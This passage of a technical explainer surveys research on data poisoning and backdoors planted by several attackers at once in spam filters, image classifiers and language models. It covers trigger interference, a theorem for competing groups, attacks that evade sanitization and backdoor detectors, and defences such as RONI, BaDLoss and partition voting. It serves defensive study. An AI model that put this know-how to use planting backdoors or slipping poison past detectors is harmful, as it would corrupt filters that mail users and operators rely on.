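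Better evidence of interference comes from text classification. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on 20,000 résumés to predict each résumé's occupation from ten options. Two groups of users inserted a special character throughout their résumés and changed the occupation labels, hoping the model would assign any résumé with that character to the occupation they wanted.

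Technically this is a backdoor, but the groups need not be malicious. Karan and colleagues study people who band together to influence an algorithm that affects them, such as fans promoting a little-known musician. A mail provider will have similar groups. For example, members of a charity might agree to mark its newsletter "not spam", and their reports would show that coordination.

In the worst case, a group that succeeded almost 100% of the time alone succeeded only about 25% of the time when the other group was active. Much depended on the characters and the goals:

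- If the groups used different characters to reach the same occupation, neither lost much.
- If they used the same character for different occupations, both lost some of their success.
- If both the characters and the occupations differed, the result depended on which characters they used. Curly brackets, which occasionally occur in ordinary résumés, caused no conflict, and small groups even helped each other. Two rare symbols that no ordinary résumé contained caused a serious one.

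The rare symbols probably clashed because of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces for the model. It turned both symbols into the same piece, so the model received one piece with two contradictory labels. One group then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed. Something similar could happen in a mail filter that converts look-alike letters to a standard form before learning from them. Two attackers could disguise a word differently and still attach contradictory labels to the same token.

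Groups can also interfere with one another even when they mark different things. In another experiment by Karan and colleagues, groups of 10 to 50 people changed their film ratings to influence a recommender system. Two groups promoting different films helped each other, and so did two groups demoting different films. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, although the researchers had built them around viewers with very different tastes.

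### Backdoors that worked side by side

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Datta and colleagues. They planted seven backdoors in a classifier for CIFAR10 photographs and six in a classifier for GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. Every backdoor had a different target label, and no picture carried two triggers. Each attack also kept all the poisoned pictures it used when run alone.

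| Trigger | Photographs, alone | Photographs, together | Traffic signs, alone | Traffic signs, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch in a corner | 92.9% | 91.6% | 90.4% | 93.2% |
| Single pixel in a corner | 67.1% | 35.0% | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Faint random noise | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Faint dimple pattern | 99.9% | 96.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Faint stripes | 18.9% | 45.4% | 57.0% | 49.4% |
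| Computer-optimised pattern | 75.6% | 99.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Change in image frequencies | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

With all the backdoors present, clean accuracy was 91.8% on the photographs and 97.1% on the signs, within about half a percentage point of the average with only one backdoor.

The single pixel gave the strangest results. On traffic signs it failed completely alone but worked 93% of the time alongside other attacks. Alex and colleagues suggest that the patch, which was in the same corner, made the model more sensitive to that part of the picture. The results on photographs don't support this hypothesis well, because the patch was also present there and the single pixel's success fell by about half. Even so, the traffic-sign result is a reason not to dismiss an attack just because it failed when tested alone.

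In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) planted ten kinds of trigger at once in the CIFAR10 photographs. They varied the amount of poisoned data and the attackers' goals. The table gives the average success of the ten triggers across four types of model.

| Share of the data each trigger poisoned | All triggers lead to one label | Each trigger moves a picture to the next label in the list | Random target labels |
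|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.5% | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| 0.1% | 82.9% | 38.4% | 65.7% |
| 0.05% | 64.0% | 15.4% | 41.2% |
| 0.02% | 33.3% | 3.0% | 23.3% |

The backdoors clearly coexisted when each trigger appeared in 1% of the data. Most of them failed when that share fell to 0.02%, or ten pictures per trigger. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak triggers rather than interference. That seems reasonable, but a firm answer would require comparing how well each trigger works alone and alongside the others at the same share.

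Two of the ten triggers were a checkerboard and an altered version of the same checkerboard. With a shared target label, both succeeded almost every time at the 1% share. With random targets, their success rates fell to 51.6% and 41.8%, while the other eight stayed above 88%. This is probably because the model often responded to one checkerboard as if it were the other, which helps neither attacker unless both have the same target label.

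Results for language models are similar. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, trained three models on data with wrong labels attached to trigger phrases. Each phrase appeared in 150 poisoned examples, whether or not the other phrases were present. One phrase succeeded 89.5% of the time alone and 88.2% with two others. Across all three models, the difference was never much more than one percentage point. A phrase that the models had not learned as a trigger appeared to succeed about 20% of the time because the models made mistakes.

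Sivapiromrat and colleagues then chose phrases that one of the models represented in similar ways. Training on several of these together made the backdoor less specific to its exact trigger. After training on the original phrase alone, its first word by itself triggered the backdoor 42.7% of the time. Adding closely related phrases to the training raised this to 70.9%, while adding more distant phrases left it almost unchanged at 43.0%. Attackers who want the same answer and happen to choose similar wording may therefore strengthen one another's attacks without coordinating.

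### What explains the different results

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Poisoned data per attacker or trigger | Target labels | Similarity of the triggers | Effect of company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Falls from about 12% of all data to 2.4% with five attackers | Mostly the same | Random patterns of one kind | Large losses |
| Alex and colleagues | Unchanged | Different | Mostly very different | Usually small, with gains and losses |
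| Li and colleagues | 1% in the strongest test | Same or different | Two alike, the rest mostly distinct | High success, except for the two alike with different targets |
| Karan and colleagues | Unchanged | Same or different | Distinct, identical, or identical after tokenizing | From slight gains to losses of up to 75% |
| Sivapiromrat and colleagues | Unchanged | Apparently the same | Distinct or deliberately similar | No real change, or gains |

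The shrinking data share may explain part of the 2021 results, but it can't explain all of them. The attackers together always supplied 60% of the data, so each new attacker reduced the share of the others. But even 2.4% is more than the 1% that was enough for most triggers in the experiments of Li and colleagues.

Differences in target labels don't explain the losses either. When Datta and colleagues gave two attackers different targets on the digits, success fell further, from 45.0% and 53.3% with a shared target to 26.7% and 33.3%. So sharing a target helped there too, but not enough to prevent the losses.

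The other experiments mostly fit one rule. Attackers hinder each other if the model confuses their triggers and they want different answers from it. If they want the same answer, the confusion helps them, and if the model can tell the triggers apart, they have little effect on each other. This rule is an inference from separate experiments, none of which varied data share, targets and trigger similarity together. It doesn't explain the large losses in 2021 among attackers with a shared target, or why the single-pixel trigger worked so much better on traffic signs when other attackers were present.

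The type of classifier probably matters too. Karan and colleagues found much weaker interactions in logistic regression, a simple method that adds up evidence from separate features, than in their language model. But the groups had little influence on logistic regression even when they acted alone, so a rival had less influence to reduce.

### Attacks at different times

Most of these experiments trained a model once on all the data, which resembles rebuilding a spam filter from the full archive every week. Updating the existing filter with new mail may give different results, because later attacks can overwrite the effects of earlier ones.

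Li and colleagues tested this by adding one trigger at a time and continuing to train the same model. A single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.9% to 41.0% after the next attacker added a trigger, and to 2.5% after another did. But some backdoors later recovered. A checkerboard trigger's success rate had fallen to 45%, but it rose back to 100% when a later attacker planted a trigger with similar pixels.

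A backdoor that has stopped working may therefore only be dormant. If the voting group planted a phrase in March and it stopped working in April, a different attacker could revive it in June by planting a similar one.

### A rule for competing groups

In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about when a group succeeds in planting an association while other groups are active. Like Karan and colleagues, they mainly consider legitimate groups. Their running example is residents' groups in a city that want an algorithm to recommend trees, cooling centres or flood protection for their neighbourhoods. They note that the mathematics applies equally to harmful coordination and to a platform's defence against it.

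Consider a group c that wants the filter to treat a phrase as a sign of ham. Leaving out sampling error, the group is certain to succeed with that phrase if

α_c · p_c − Σ_d α_d · Δ_d − α₀ · Δ₀ > ε / (1 − ε).

The left-hand side is the group's margin, and its terms have the following meanings:

- α_c is the share of the training data that the group supplies, and p_c is the share of its messages that contain the phrase. Their product is the strength of the group's signal.
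- α_d is the share supplied by another group d. Δ_d is the share of that group's messages that have the phrase and are spam by label, minus the share that have the phrase and are ham by label. It is positive for an opponent, negative for an ally and zero for a group that doesn't use the phrase.
- α₀ and Δ₀ are the same two quantities for the public, meaning everyone who belongs to no group.
- ε measures how far the filter is from one that always chooses the more common label in its training data. A filter with ε = 0.01 behaves as if someone had replaced 1% of that data with arbitrary examples.

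If there are more than two labels, Δ uses the strongest rival label. A real group may plant its phrase in many kinds of message. The theorem's margin condition then applies to each kind separately, and the guaranteed success rate is the share of messages with a large enough margin.

For a worked example, imagine a filter that considers only whether one phrase is present, and set ε to zero. The voting group supplies 2% of the training data, puts the phrase in all of its messages and labels them "not spam". The phrase also occurs in 1% of the public's mail, always in messages labelled as spam. A second group may use the phrase in all of its messages too. Out of 100,000 training messages, the counts are:

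| Second group | Messages with the phrase labelled ham | Messages with the phrase labelled spam | Voting group's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 980 | +0.0102 |
| 1%, opposed | 2,000 | 1,970 | +0.0003 |
| 1.1%, opposed | 2,000 | 2,069 | −0.0007 |
| 1%, allied | 3,000 | 970 | +0.0203 |

In the second row, for instance, the calculation is 0.02 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 − 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0003. The opposed group needs about half as many messages as the voting group because the public is on its side.

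The outcome changes abruptly, from an outright win for the voting group against 1,000 opposing messages to an outright loss against 1,100. If the filter is slightly imperfect, with ε = 0.01, the margin has to exceed 0.0101, so the voting group would barely keep its guarantee when acting alone and would lose it against the opposed 1% group. Without the guarantee, the theorem doesn't settle whether the attack succeeds.

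The same formula shows why colluding attackers can be dangerous even if each supplies only a small share of the data. Five groups that each supply 0.4% of the data and plant the same phrase have the same combined margin as one group with 2%, or +0.0102. If each group plants a different phrase, and each phrase is as common in the public's spam as the original, each group's margin is 0.004 − 0.98 × 0.01 = −0.0058 and all five fail. Under the theorem, the result is the same whether the groups planned to use the same phrase or chose it by chance.

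An attacker needs little data to change how the filter treats a rare phrase. If a phrase occurs in only one in 10,000 of the public's messages, a group can outweigh those messages with just over 0.01% of the training data. Removing an established association is harder, because the group has to outweigh all the honest examples that support it. The voting group would find it much easier to make an unusual phrase look trustworthy than to make the filter trust a product name that appears in a lot of spam.

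*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier, less precise guarantee based on how rare the phrase is, how much the groups overlap and how far their goals differ. In the example, it guarantees success on 51% of messages when the voting group acts alone, 1.5% against the opposed 1% group and 51.5% with the ally. This bound doesn't count an ally as an opponent, but it leaves out what the ally's data contributes to the group's success. The 2026 theorem includes that contribution, which is important if an operator wants to know what several small groups can achieve together.

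### From the theorem to real filters

The full theorem subtracts allowances for sampling error, because a group sees only its own data and has to estimate everyone else's. These allowances can be so large that, by the published formula, the training set would need about 7.5 million messages before the voting group, acting alone, could be 95% confident that its margin was positive. The operator has the whole training set and can count the labels, so the attack may work long before the attackers can be sure that it will.

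Battiloro and colleagues tested the theorem on classifiers trained on artificial data and on US census records. Two groups together changed 30% of the training data. If they wanted the same label, both succeeded every time, however unequal their sizes. If they wanted different labels for the same features, a group with 65% of the changed data succeeded every time and its rival never did. With an even split, one group's success rate ranged from 52% to 100%, depending on the data and the classifier.

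Gradient-boosted trees, which can learn complicated combinations of features, met the guarantee in all 60 tests. Logistic regression fell short in two of its 60 because it gives each feature a separate weight and couldn't represent the particular combination the groups had planted. Many spam filters also add up evidence from separate words, so for mail the theorem is a rough guide to which attacker has the advantage.

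In a filter of that kind, two opposed attacks of equal size don't necessarily cancel out. In the earlier SpamBayes example, 20 poisoned messages labelled as spam raised the score of "tender" from 0.14 to 0.69. If an opposed attacker adds 20 messages containing "tender" to the training set, labelled as ham, the score falls only to 0.42. The 40 poisoned messages outweigh the ten unpoisoned ones, so a word that was a useful sign of legitimate mail is now almost no evidence either way. The second attacker would need about 140 messages to bring the score back to 0.14.

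The theorem is also limited because it assumes each group's behaviour is fixed, whereas rival attackers may respond to one another. Battiloro and colleagues leave contests between hostile groups to future work.

### What an operator may assume

It is safest to assume that each poisoning attack will succeed about as often as it would alone, and that attackers with the same goal may do better together. When estimating how much poisoned data the filter can tolerate, the operator should therefore add up the shares from all groups that might push the same phrase towards the same label, even if they show no sign of colluding. The operator should count attackers who use clearly different phrases separately, and expect several of their attacks to work at once.

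Rivalry between attackers sometimes protects the filter, but the operator can't rely on it. An attacker can avoid a conflict by choosing a different phrase, or win it by submitting more data. Either outcome of a conflict may also harm the operator. When the voting group and the competitor both target a trade's vocabulary, for example, the filter lets spam through if the voting group wins and blocks the honest newsletter if the competitor wins.

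Large numbers of weak attackers also do damage. In the 2021 experiments on the digits, 100 attackers succeeded only 5% of the time on average, but clean accuracy fell to 68.1%, from 96.1% with one attacker. Datta and colleagues nevertheless built a defence on this interference by adding harmless simulated attackers to the training data. This differs from relying on real attackers to cancel each other out, because the pictures the defender adds keep their correct labels.

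Rivalry also makes it risky to deal with one attacker at a time. In the worked example, the opposed group with 1.1% of the data was just strong enough to stop the voting group. If the operator deletes the opposed group's false reports, the voting group's margin rises from −0.0007 to about +0.01, and its spam starts getting through the filter. Before deleting one group's labels, the operator should retrain a copy of the filter without them and check which other messages it classifies differently.

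## Removing or outvoting training data poisoned by several attackers

An operator must notice a suspicious group before retraining the filter without that group's labels. If no group stands out, the operator can search the training data for poisoned examples and delete them, or train the filter so that a few examples cannot decide its answer. Researchers designed most methods of both kinds for a single attacker, and some stop working when there are several.

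### Two attacks on SpamBayes and two defences

In 2008, Nelson and colleagues tested both attacks and defences on real mail. The attacks put words from legitimate mail into spam so that the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam.

One version of the dictionary attack used 98,568 words from an English dictionary. A more harmful version used the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussions, which include slang and common misspellings. When its messages made up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of ham. The focused attack, which aims to block one particular message, works even if the attacker can guess only some of its words. With 300 attack messages and a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the targets. A 2009 follow-up, *Misleading Learners*, added an attack that gets spam into the inbox.

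The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests how much a message would harm the filter before the filter learns from it. The operator draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages from older mail, trains the filter with and without the new message, and compares the errors on the validation messages. After five draws, the operator rejects the message if the average harm is too large. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly delivered ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. Any limit between these values would have rejected every dictionary message and no ordinary spam in the trial, though the trial included only 120 ordinary spam messages.

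RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. It detects harm only to mail that resembles the validation messages, and a focused attack harms a message that hasn't arrived yet. In the earlier example, "tender" occurs in 9 of 1,000 ham messages, so a validation set with 25 ham messages has a 20% chance of containing the word.

The other defence moves the filter's thresholds. If an attack raised every score by the same amount, the messages would stay in the same order, and higher thresholds would restore the old decisions. The operator trains on half of the mail, scores the other half, and computes for each possible threshold t

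g(t) = S(t) / (S(t) + H(t)),

where S(t) is the number of spam messages that score below t and H(t) the number of ham messages that score above it. The lower threshold goes where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95 (or 0.10 and 0.90). Under dictionary attacks, the adjusted filter never put ham in the spam folder and marked only a moderate amount "unsure". But it also marked almost all spam "unsure", even when attack mail was just 1% of the inbox. The competitor would fail to get the newsletter treated as spam, but the bulk seller would no longer have to worry about the spam folder either.

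### Poison that looks harmless one message at a time

Several attackers can do serious damage without any one message standing out. Suppose five contractors want to block the same rival's bids, and each sends four spam messages containing "tender". The SpamBayes formula, with the same mail as before, gives these scores:

| Poisoned messages in the training set | Score of "tender" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 |
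| 1 | 0.21 |
| 4 (one attacker) | 0.37 |
| 16 (four attackers) | 0.64 |
| 19 | 0.68 |
| 20 (all five) | 0.69 |

Adding one poisoned message to clean mail raises the score of "tender" from 0.14 to 0.21, so the word still counts as a sign of ham. Removing one message from the full set lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.68, and removing everything one attacker sent lowers it only to 0.64. A test of single messages or single attackers would therefore probably reject nothing, even with a validation set full of bids.

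Testing all 20 messages together would reveal the problem, but the operator has to know which messages belong together. With 20 suspicious groups, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three to try. The operator could sensibly start with groups that share a rare word and a label, but the test would still miss a group if a rival attacker is currently cancelling its effect.

Tests for unusual messages have a similar weakness. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) examines five of them. One discards any example that is far from its fifth-nearest neighbour. If an attacker submits two nearly identical messages, each has only one close neighbour and the test discards both. If five attackers who rent the same kit each submit two such messages, even without coordinating, each of the ten messages has nine close neighbours and the test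 keeps them all.

Koh and colleagues built coordinated attacks that got past all five tests. On Enron mail, 3% poisoned data raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24%. This is close to a worst case, since their attacker knew the clean training data, the test messages and the operator's procedure. Older attacks that weren't designed to evade the tests failed, so cleaning is still worth doing against careless attackers. Some messages that pass an automatic test may also look odd to a person.

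### Why detectors built for one backdoor miss several

Backdoor detectors often look for one attacked class that differs from many normal ones. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any picture to that class. A backdoor makes this change unusually small for the attacked class, so the detector raises an alarm if the change for one class is far below the median.

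Suppose a normal class needs a change of size 100 and an attacked class needs one of size 20. If one class in ten has a backdoor, the median is 100 and the attacked class stands out. If seven do, the median is 20 and no class falls below it. Alex and colleagues offer this explanation for Neural Cleanse's failure, and it fits their experiment on CIFAR10 photographs, in which seven backdoors led to seven of the ten classes. But Neural Cleanse also failed in their experiment on traffic signs, where only six of the 43 classes had backdoors and the median should have stayed normal, so something else must also go wrong. In any case, a spam filter with two classes has no normal majority to compare with.

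The table gives the average attack success rate after several defences. The columns for one attack show averages over separate runs, each with a different backdoor.

| Defence | What it treats as suspicious | Photographs, one attack | Photographs, seven attacks | Signs, one attack | Signs, six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | A class that is unusually easy to reach | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
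| Activation Clustering | The smaller of two clusters within a class | 66.3% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 88.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | Extreme values in one direction within a class | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
| Frequency Analysis | Unnatural image frequencies | 9.9% | 28.5% | 61.2% | 73.9% |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | Examples the model learns very quickly | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| Cognitive Distillation | Pictures the model recognises from a small part | 50.5% | 67.2% | 69.7% | 81.7% |
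| BaDLoss | Examples the model learns unusually fast or slowly | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse was the best defence against single attacks but useless against six at once. Frequency Analysis appeared to work on photographs only because it discarded so much data that the model's accuracy fell to 9.8%, about the same as guessing.

### Comparing how quickly the model learns each example

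BaDLoss, the method Alex and colleagues propose, does not assume that only one class is under attack. It tracks each example's loss, which falls as the model learns that example. Some backdoors are easier to learn than ordinary pictures and others are harder, so BaDLoss looks for departures in either direction. It works as follows:

1. The operator includes 250 examples known to be clean in the training set.
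2. The operator trains a model for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and records every example's loss after each one. If the average loss suddenly jumps, as it often does with several backdoors, the operator ignores that epoch.
3. For each remaining example, the operator finds the 50 trusted examples whose losses followed the most similar course, and computes the average distance to them.
4. The operator discards the 40% of examples with the greatest average distance and trains a new model on the rest.

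If sᵢ is the list of losses for example i and g₁, …, g₅₀ are the lists for the nearest trusted examples, the average distance is

(1/50) Σⱼ ‖sᵢ − gⱼ‖.

Suppose there are three epochs and one trusted example, whose losses are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. An ordinary example with losses of 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6 is at a distance of 0.17 from it. A backdoored example that the model learns at once, with losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, is at a distance of 1.82. A backdoored example that the model hardly learns, with losses of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.2, is at 2.26. A detector that flagged only fast learning would miss this last example.

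With all the backdoors present, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate to 7.98% on the photographs and 10.29% on the traffic signs. Alex and colleagues compare this with averages of 64.48% and 84.28% for other defences, but those figures include the undefended model. Without it, the averages are only slightly lower, at 61.7% and 83.5%. BaDLoss was weaker against two of the backdoors. One made of faint stripes still worked 33.5% of the time on the photographs, and one hidden in the image frequencies worked 49.3% of the time on the signs.

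Removing data with BaDLoss makes the model less accurate. Accuracy on clean photographs fell from 91.8% to 88.4%, which is about 40% more errors. On signs it fell from 97.1% to 94.8%, or about 80% more errors. This is unsurprising given how much clean data the method discards. Only about 8% of the photographs were poisoned, so even if BaDLoss found all of them, at least four-fifths of what it discarded was clean. When there was only one backdoor, average accuracy on clean photographs fell by almost seven points. An operator who expects little poisoning should discard less, but usually doesn't know how much of the data is poisoned.

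Alex and colleagues warn that the method may discard rare kinds of data more often because their loss curves are unstable. For a mail provider, these might be messages in a minority language or invoices from an unusual trade. A set of 250 trusted messages would contain few examples of either. If too few such messages remained in the training data, the filter could start blocking legitimate ones. The operator could choose trusted messages that cover these groups and set a separate rejection limit for each group, but the experiments included neither precaution.

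An informed attacker can also choose a backdoor that the model learns at a normal speed. The success rates may not carry over to mail, because these experiments used only images. User-supplied labels add a complication, since a newsletter that half its readers report as spam will have unusual losses even without an attack.

### Decoy attackers and models that leave one contributor out

Datta and colleagues tried two defences designed for several attackers. One uses the simulated attackers mentioned earlier as decoys. Their pictures contain random patterns but have correct labels, so the model learns that such patterns don't predict the label. The defender set aside 60% of its own pictures for these decoys in the experiment.

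The other defence trains a separate model for each contributor on everyone else's data, and uses it to classify the pictures that contributor submits. An attacker acting alone can plant a backdoor in other contributors' models but not in the one that classifies its own pictures.

These are the results on CIFAR10 photographs, with the average attack success rate first and clean accuracy in brackets:

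| Attackers | No defence | Decoys | One model per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% (92.6%) | 7.4% (78.9%) | 4.5% (87.6%) |
| 5 | 22.3% (88.6%) | 6.5% (78.5%) | 3.7% (89.4%) |
| 100 | 9.3% (74.5%) | 3.1% (71.0%) | 2.2% (82.1%) |

Decoys stopped most attacks but lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. The test also favoured them, because the defender generated its decoy triggers by the same procedure the attackers used. Adding random phrases to training mail may teach the filter to ignore odd phrases, but it would not affect an attacker who uses invisible characters or a layout trick as a trigger.

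Separate models did better on both measures. With 100 attackers, they were more accurate on clean pictures than the undefended model. But the defender must know who submits each picture. That is hard with mail, because the people who supply labels are mostly recipients, while the filter has to judge senders. A phisher who hijacks an account would be judged by the model trained without the honest owner's data. Datta and colleagues accept that the defence fails if attackers share a trigger. In the running example, the voting group plants the trigger and the phisher uses it, so the model that judges the phisher leaves out the phisher's data but keeps the voting group's. A provider with a million users would also need a million models, unless it left out users in large batches.

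### Training on separate slices and taking a vote

Other defences need neither a detector nor a list of contributors. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate slices, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A hash function, which turns an example into a number by a fixed rule, assigns each example to a slice. An added example therefore enters one slice without moving any other examples, so it can change at most one vote.

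Suppose 250 models judge a message, with 180 voting "spam" and 70 voting "ham". Each vote that an attacker turns from "spam" to "ham" narrows the gap by two. In general, the answer stays the same after any number of additions or deletions up to

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here the gap is 110. If ties go to "spam", the answer withstands 55 poisoned messages. If they go to "ham", it withstands 54, because a 55th could produce a tie at 125 votes each. Either way, an attacker needs about 55 poisoned messages to change the answer.

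Real attackers will usually need more changes than the proof's minimum, because the proof assumes that a single poisoned message can make its slice's model give any answer, which is rarely true of a model trained on thousands of messages. On the other hand, altering an existing message counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different slice. A false "not spam" vote also counts as two changes if the hash depends on the label, and otherwise as one.

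More slices raise the highest possible guarantee, which is k/2, but leave each model with less to learn from. On three sets of images, this trade-off had very different results:

| Images | Slices | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half of the test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
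| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

Voting can compensate for weak models. On the digits, 3,000 models that were each right only half the time reached 93% accuracy by voting. But on photographs, going from 50 slices to 250 lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee, because the models disagreed more and the winning label's lead shrank.

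Levine and Feizi got much better results for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then learn general features from all the pictures and needs its own slice only for the labels. With 250 slices, the vote was right on 90.3% of photographs, and the vote on at least half of them withstood 124 changed labels. This would suit a provider worried only about false reports on other people's mail, but it would not cover the voting group, which writes the messages it votes on.

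### Adding up the attackers' budgets

A guarantee against 55 poisoned messages applies to the total in the training set. Suppose five attackers can each add 20. Any one of them is within the limit, and so are any two, with 40 between them. Three have 60 and exceed it, and all five have 100. If attacker i can add bᵢ messages, the operator needs

b₁ + b₂ + … + b₅ ≤ 55,

and checking that each bᵢ is below 55 is not enough.

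This is stricter than the earlier advice to add up only the groups that might push the same phrase towards the same label. That advice is for estimating what is likely to happen. The proof covers the worst case, in which any poisoned message can make the model trained on its slice misclassify any other message, so the total has to include every attacker's messages.

The operator can improve the odds by keeping the hash secret so that attackers can't choose their slices. Some of their messages will then share a slice, and others will land in slices whose models already vote "ham". The attackers would need about 91 messages, on average, to reach 55 of the 180 models that vote "spam". Four attackers with 80 messages between them would probably fall short, but five with 100 could still succeed in the worst case. Using 500 slices would help more. If the votes split in the same proportions, 360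 to 140, the limit would be 110 messages, which is more than the five attackers have. Whether the votes would split that way depends on how well each model can learn from half as much mail.

For a large provider that trains on a million messages, even 110 is only about 0.01% of them, while the voting group in the earlier example supplied 2%. The limit depends on the number of slices and doesn't grow with the amount of mail. Assigning messages to slices by the account that labeled them, instead of individually, would make the guarantee more useful, because one account could then change only one vote however many reports it made. The same 180–70 result would withstand about 55 dishonest accounts. Groups with thousands of accounts would still exceed that, which is one reason to limit the influence of user reports in other ways too.

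Assigning slices by campaign would put all of an attacker's accounts in one slice, but the proof would no longer hold, because it requires each message's slice to depend on that message alone. Programs that group messages into campaigns compare them with one another, so an attacker could add messages that move honest mail into different groups, affecting many slices at once.

### How well voting works on text

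In *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, Gupta and Krishna (2023) planted a backdoor in a spam filter built on BERT, a small language model, and trained on Enron mail. Without a defence, the filter classified messages with the trigger as legitimate mail 99.9% of the time. Voting among five models reduced this to 60.2%, and voting among 100 to 12.9%.

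The formal guarantee doesn't explain this success, because with 100 slices it covers at most 50 messages, and attacks of this type used up to about 300. Most of the models probably failed to learn the trigger because 300 messages spread over 100 slices leave only about three in each. If so, attackers who share a trigger would again strengthen one another, while attackers with different triggers would each remain weak. Gupta and Krishna tested attacks separately, so this is a guess.

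The defence lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 95.5%. The filter made more than seven times as many errors on ordinary mail, which a provider could hardly accept if many of them were blocked ham. Gupta and Krishna also trained a single model to imitate the 100 voters. It was more accurate than the voters, at 96.7%, and slightly more resistant, with an attack success rate of 11.8%. It also takes less computing, because only one model has to judge each message. But it learns from the whole training set, so the proof no longer applies to it.

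Pei, Jia and colleagues (2023) argue in *TextGuard* that slicing by message gives weak guarantees for text, because it tolerates only a very small share of poisoned messages, such as under 1%. They instead divide the words, using a hash to assign each one to one of m groups. Each model trains on and classifies only the words in its group. The trigger "cf" always falls in the same group, so it affects only one model even if it appears in thousands of messages. If nine models vote seven to two for "spam", a two-word trigger can at worst change the vote to five to four, and the message is still blocked.

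On film reviews, this reduced one backdoor's success rate to 17.5%, while the rate stayed above 90% under every other practical defence tested. The attackers' budgets still add up, but the total is counted in distinct trigger words. Five attackers with different two-word triggers could affect ten groups between them, but only two if they all used the same trigger. The method offers no such protection against a dictionary attack, which would put words into every group.

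Some refinements help less with mail than with other tasks. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second vote between the two leading classes, which raised the share of images with a correct and guaranteed answer by up to 3–4 percentage points. A filter that chooses only between spam and ham gains nothing, since the second vote would repeat the first. The method might help a filter that also has classes for phishing and bulk mail. *PECAN* combines slicing with guarantees against changes to the input, which matters for backdoors because the attacker also controls the incoming message. Its tests covered images and malware.

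Newer language models make slicing more practical because they have learned a lot before they see the operator's data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, trained 500 copies of a small model to choose software tools, giving each copy 100 examples. By voting, the copies picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples, or 0.5%, to make the system call a different tool. This is almost the highest guarantee 500 slices can give. The guarantee doesn't cover poison in the data the original model learned from, which all 500 copies share.

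Ghitu and Wicker also ran real attacks on models trained to follow people's preferences, poisoning 10% of the data. A vote among 20 models cut the attacks' success rates from as high as 48.9% to below 6%, although with 20 slices, the guarantee can cover at most ten changes. The main obstacle is speed. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel removes the delay, but a mail provider would still have to pay for the extra computing on every message. Retraining only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but accuracy dropped to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

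## Using spam reports when organised groups also submit them

Dividing the training data by account can stop a few dozen dishonest accounts from changing the filter's answer, but an organised group may submit reports from thousands of accounts. The operator can't ignore all reports, because recipients know better than anyone whether they wanted a message, but attackers submit false reports of both kinds, "spam" and "not spam".

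### Why trusting one kind of report more helps an attacker

In the running example, the voting group votes "not spam" on its own advertisements, and the competitor reports a rival's newsletter as spam. Suppose the filter follows the majority vote on each campaign. Honest users have cast 950 spam reports and 50 "not spam" votes on one advertisement, and 20 spam reports and 100 "not spam" votes on the newsletter. The table shows how many false votes each attacker needs, depending on how much a "not spam" vote counts compared with a spam report. All the numbers are invented.

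| A "not spam" vote counts as | False votes needed to deliver the advertisement | False reports needed to block the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| 1/5 of a spam report | 4,701 | 1 |
| 1 spam report | 901 | 81 |
| 2 spam reports | 426 | 181 |

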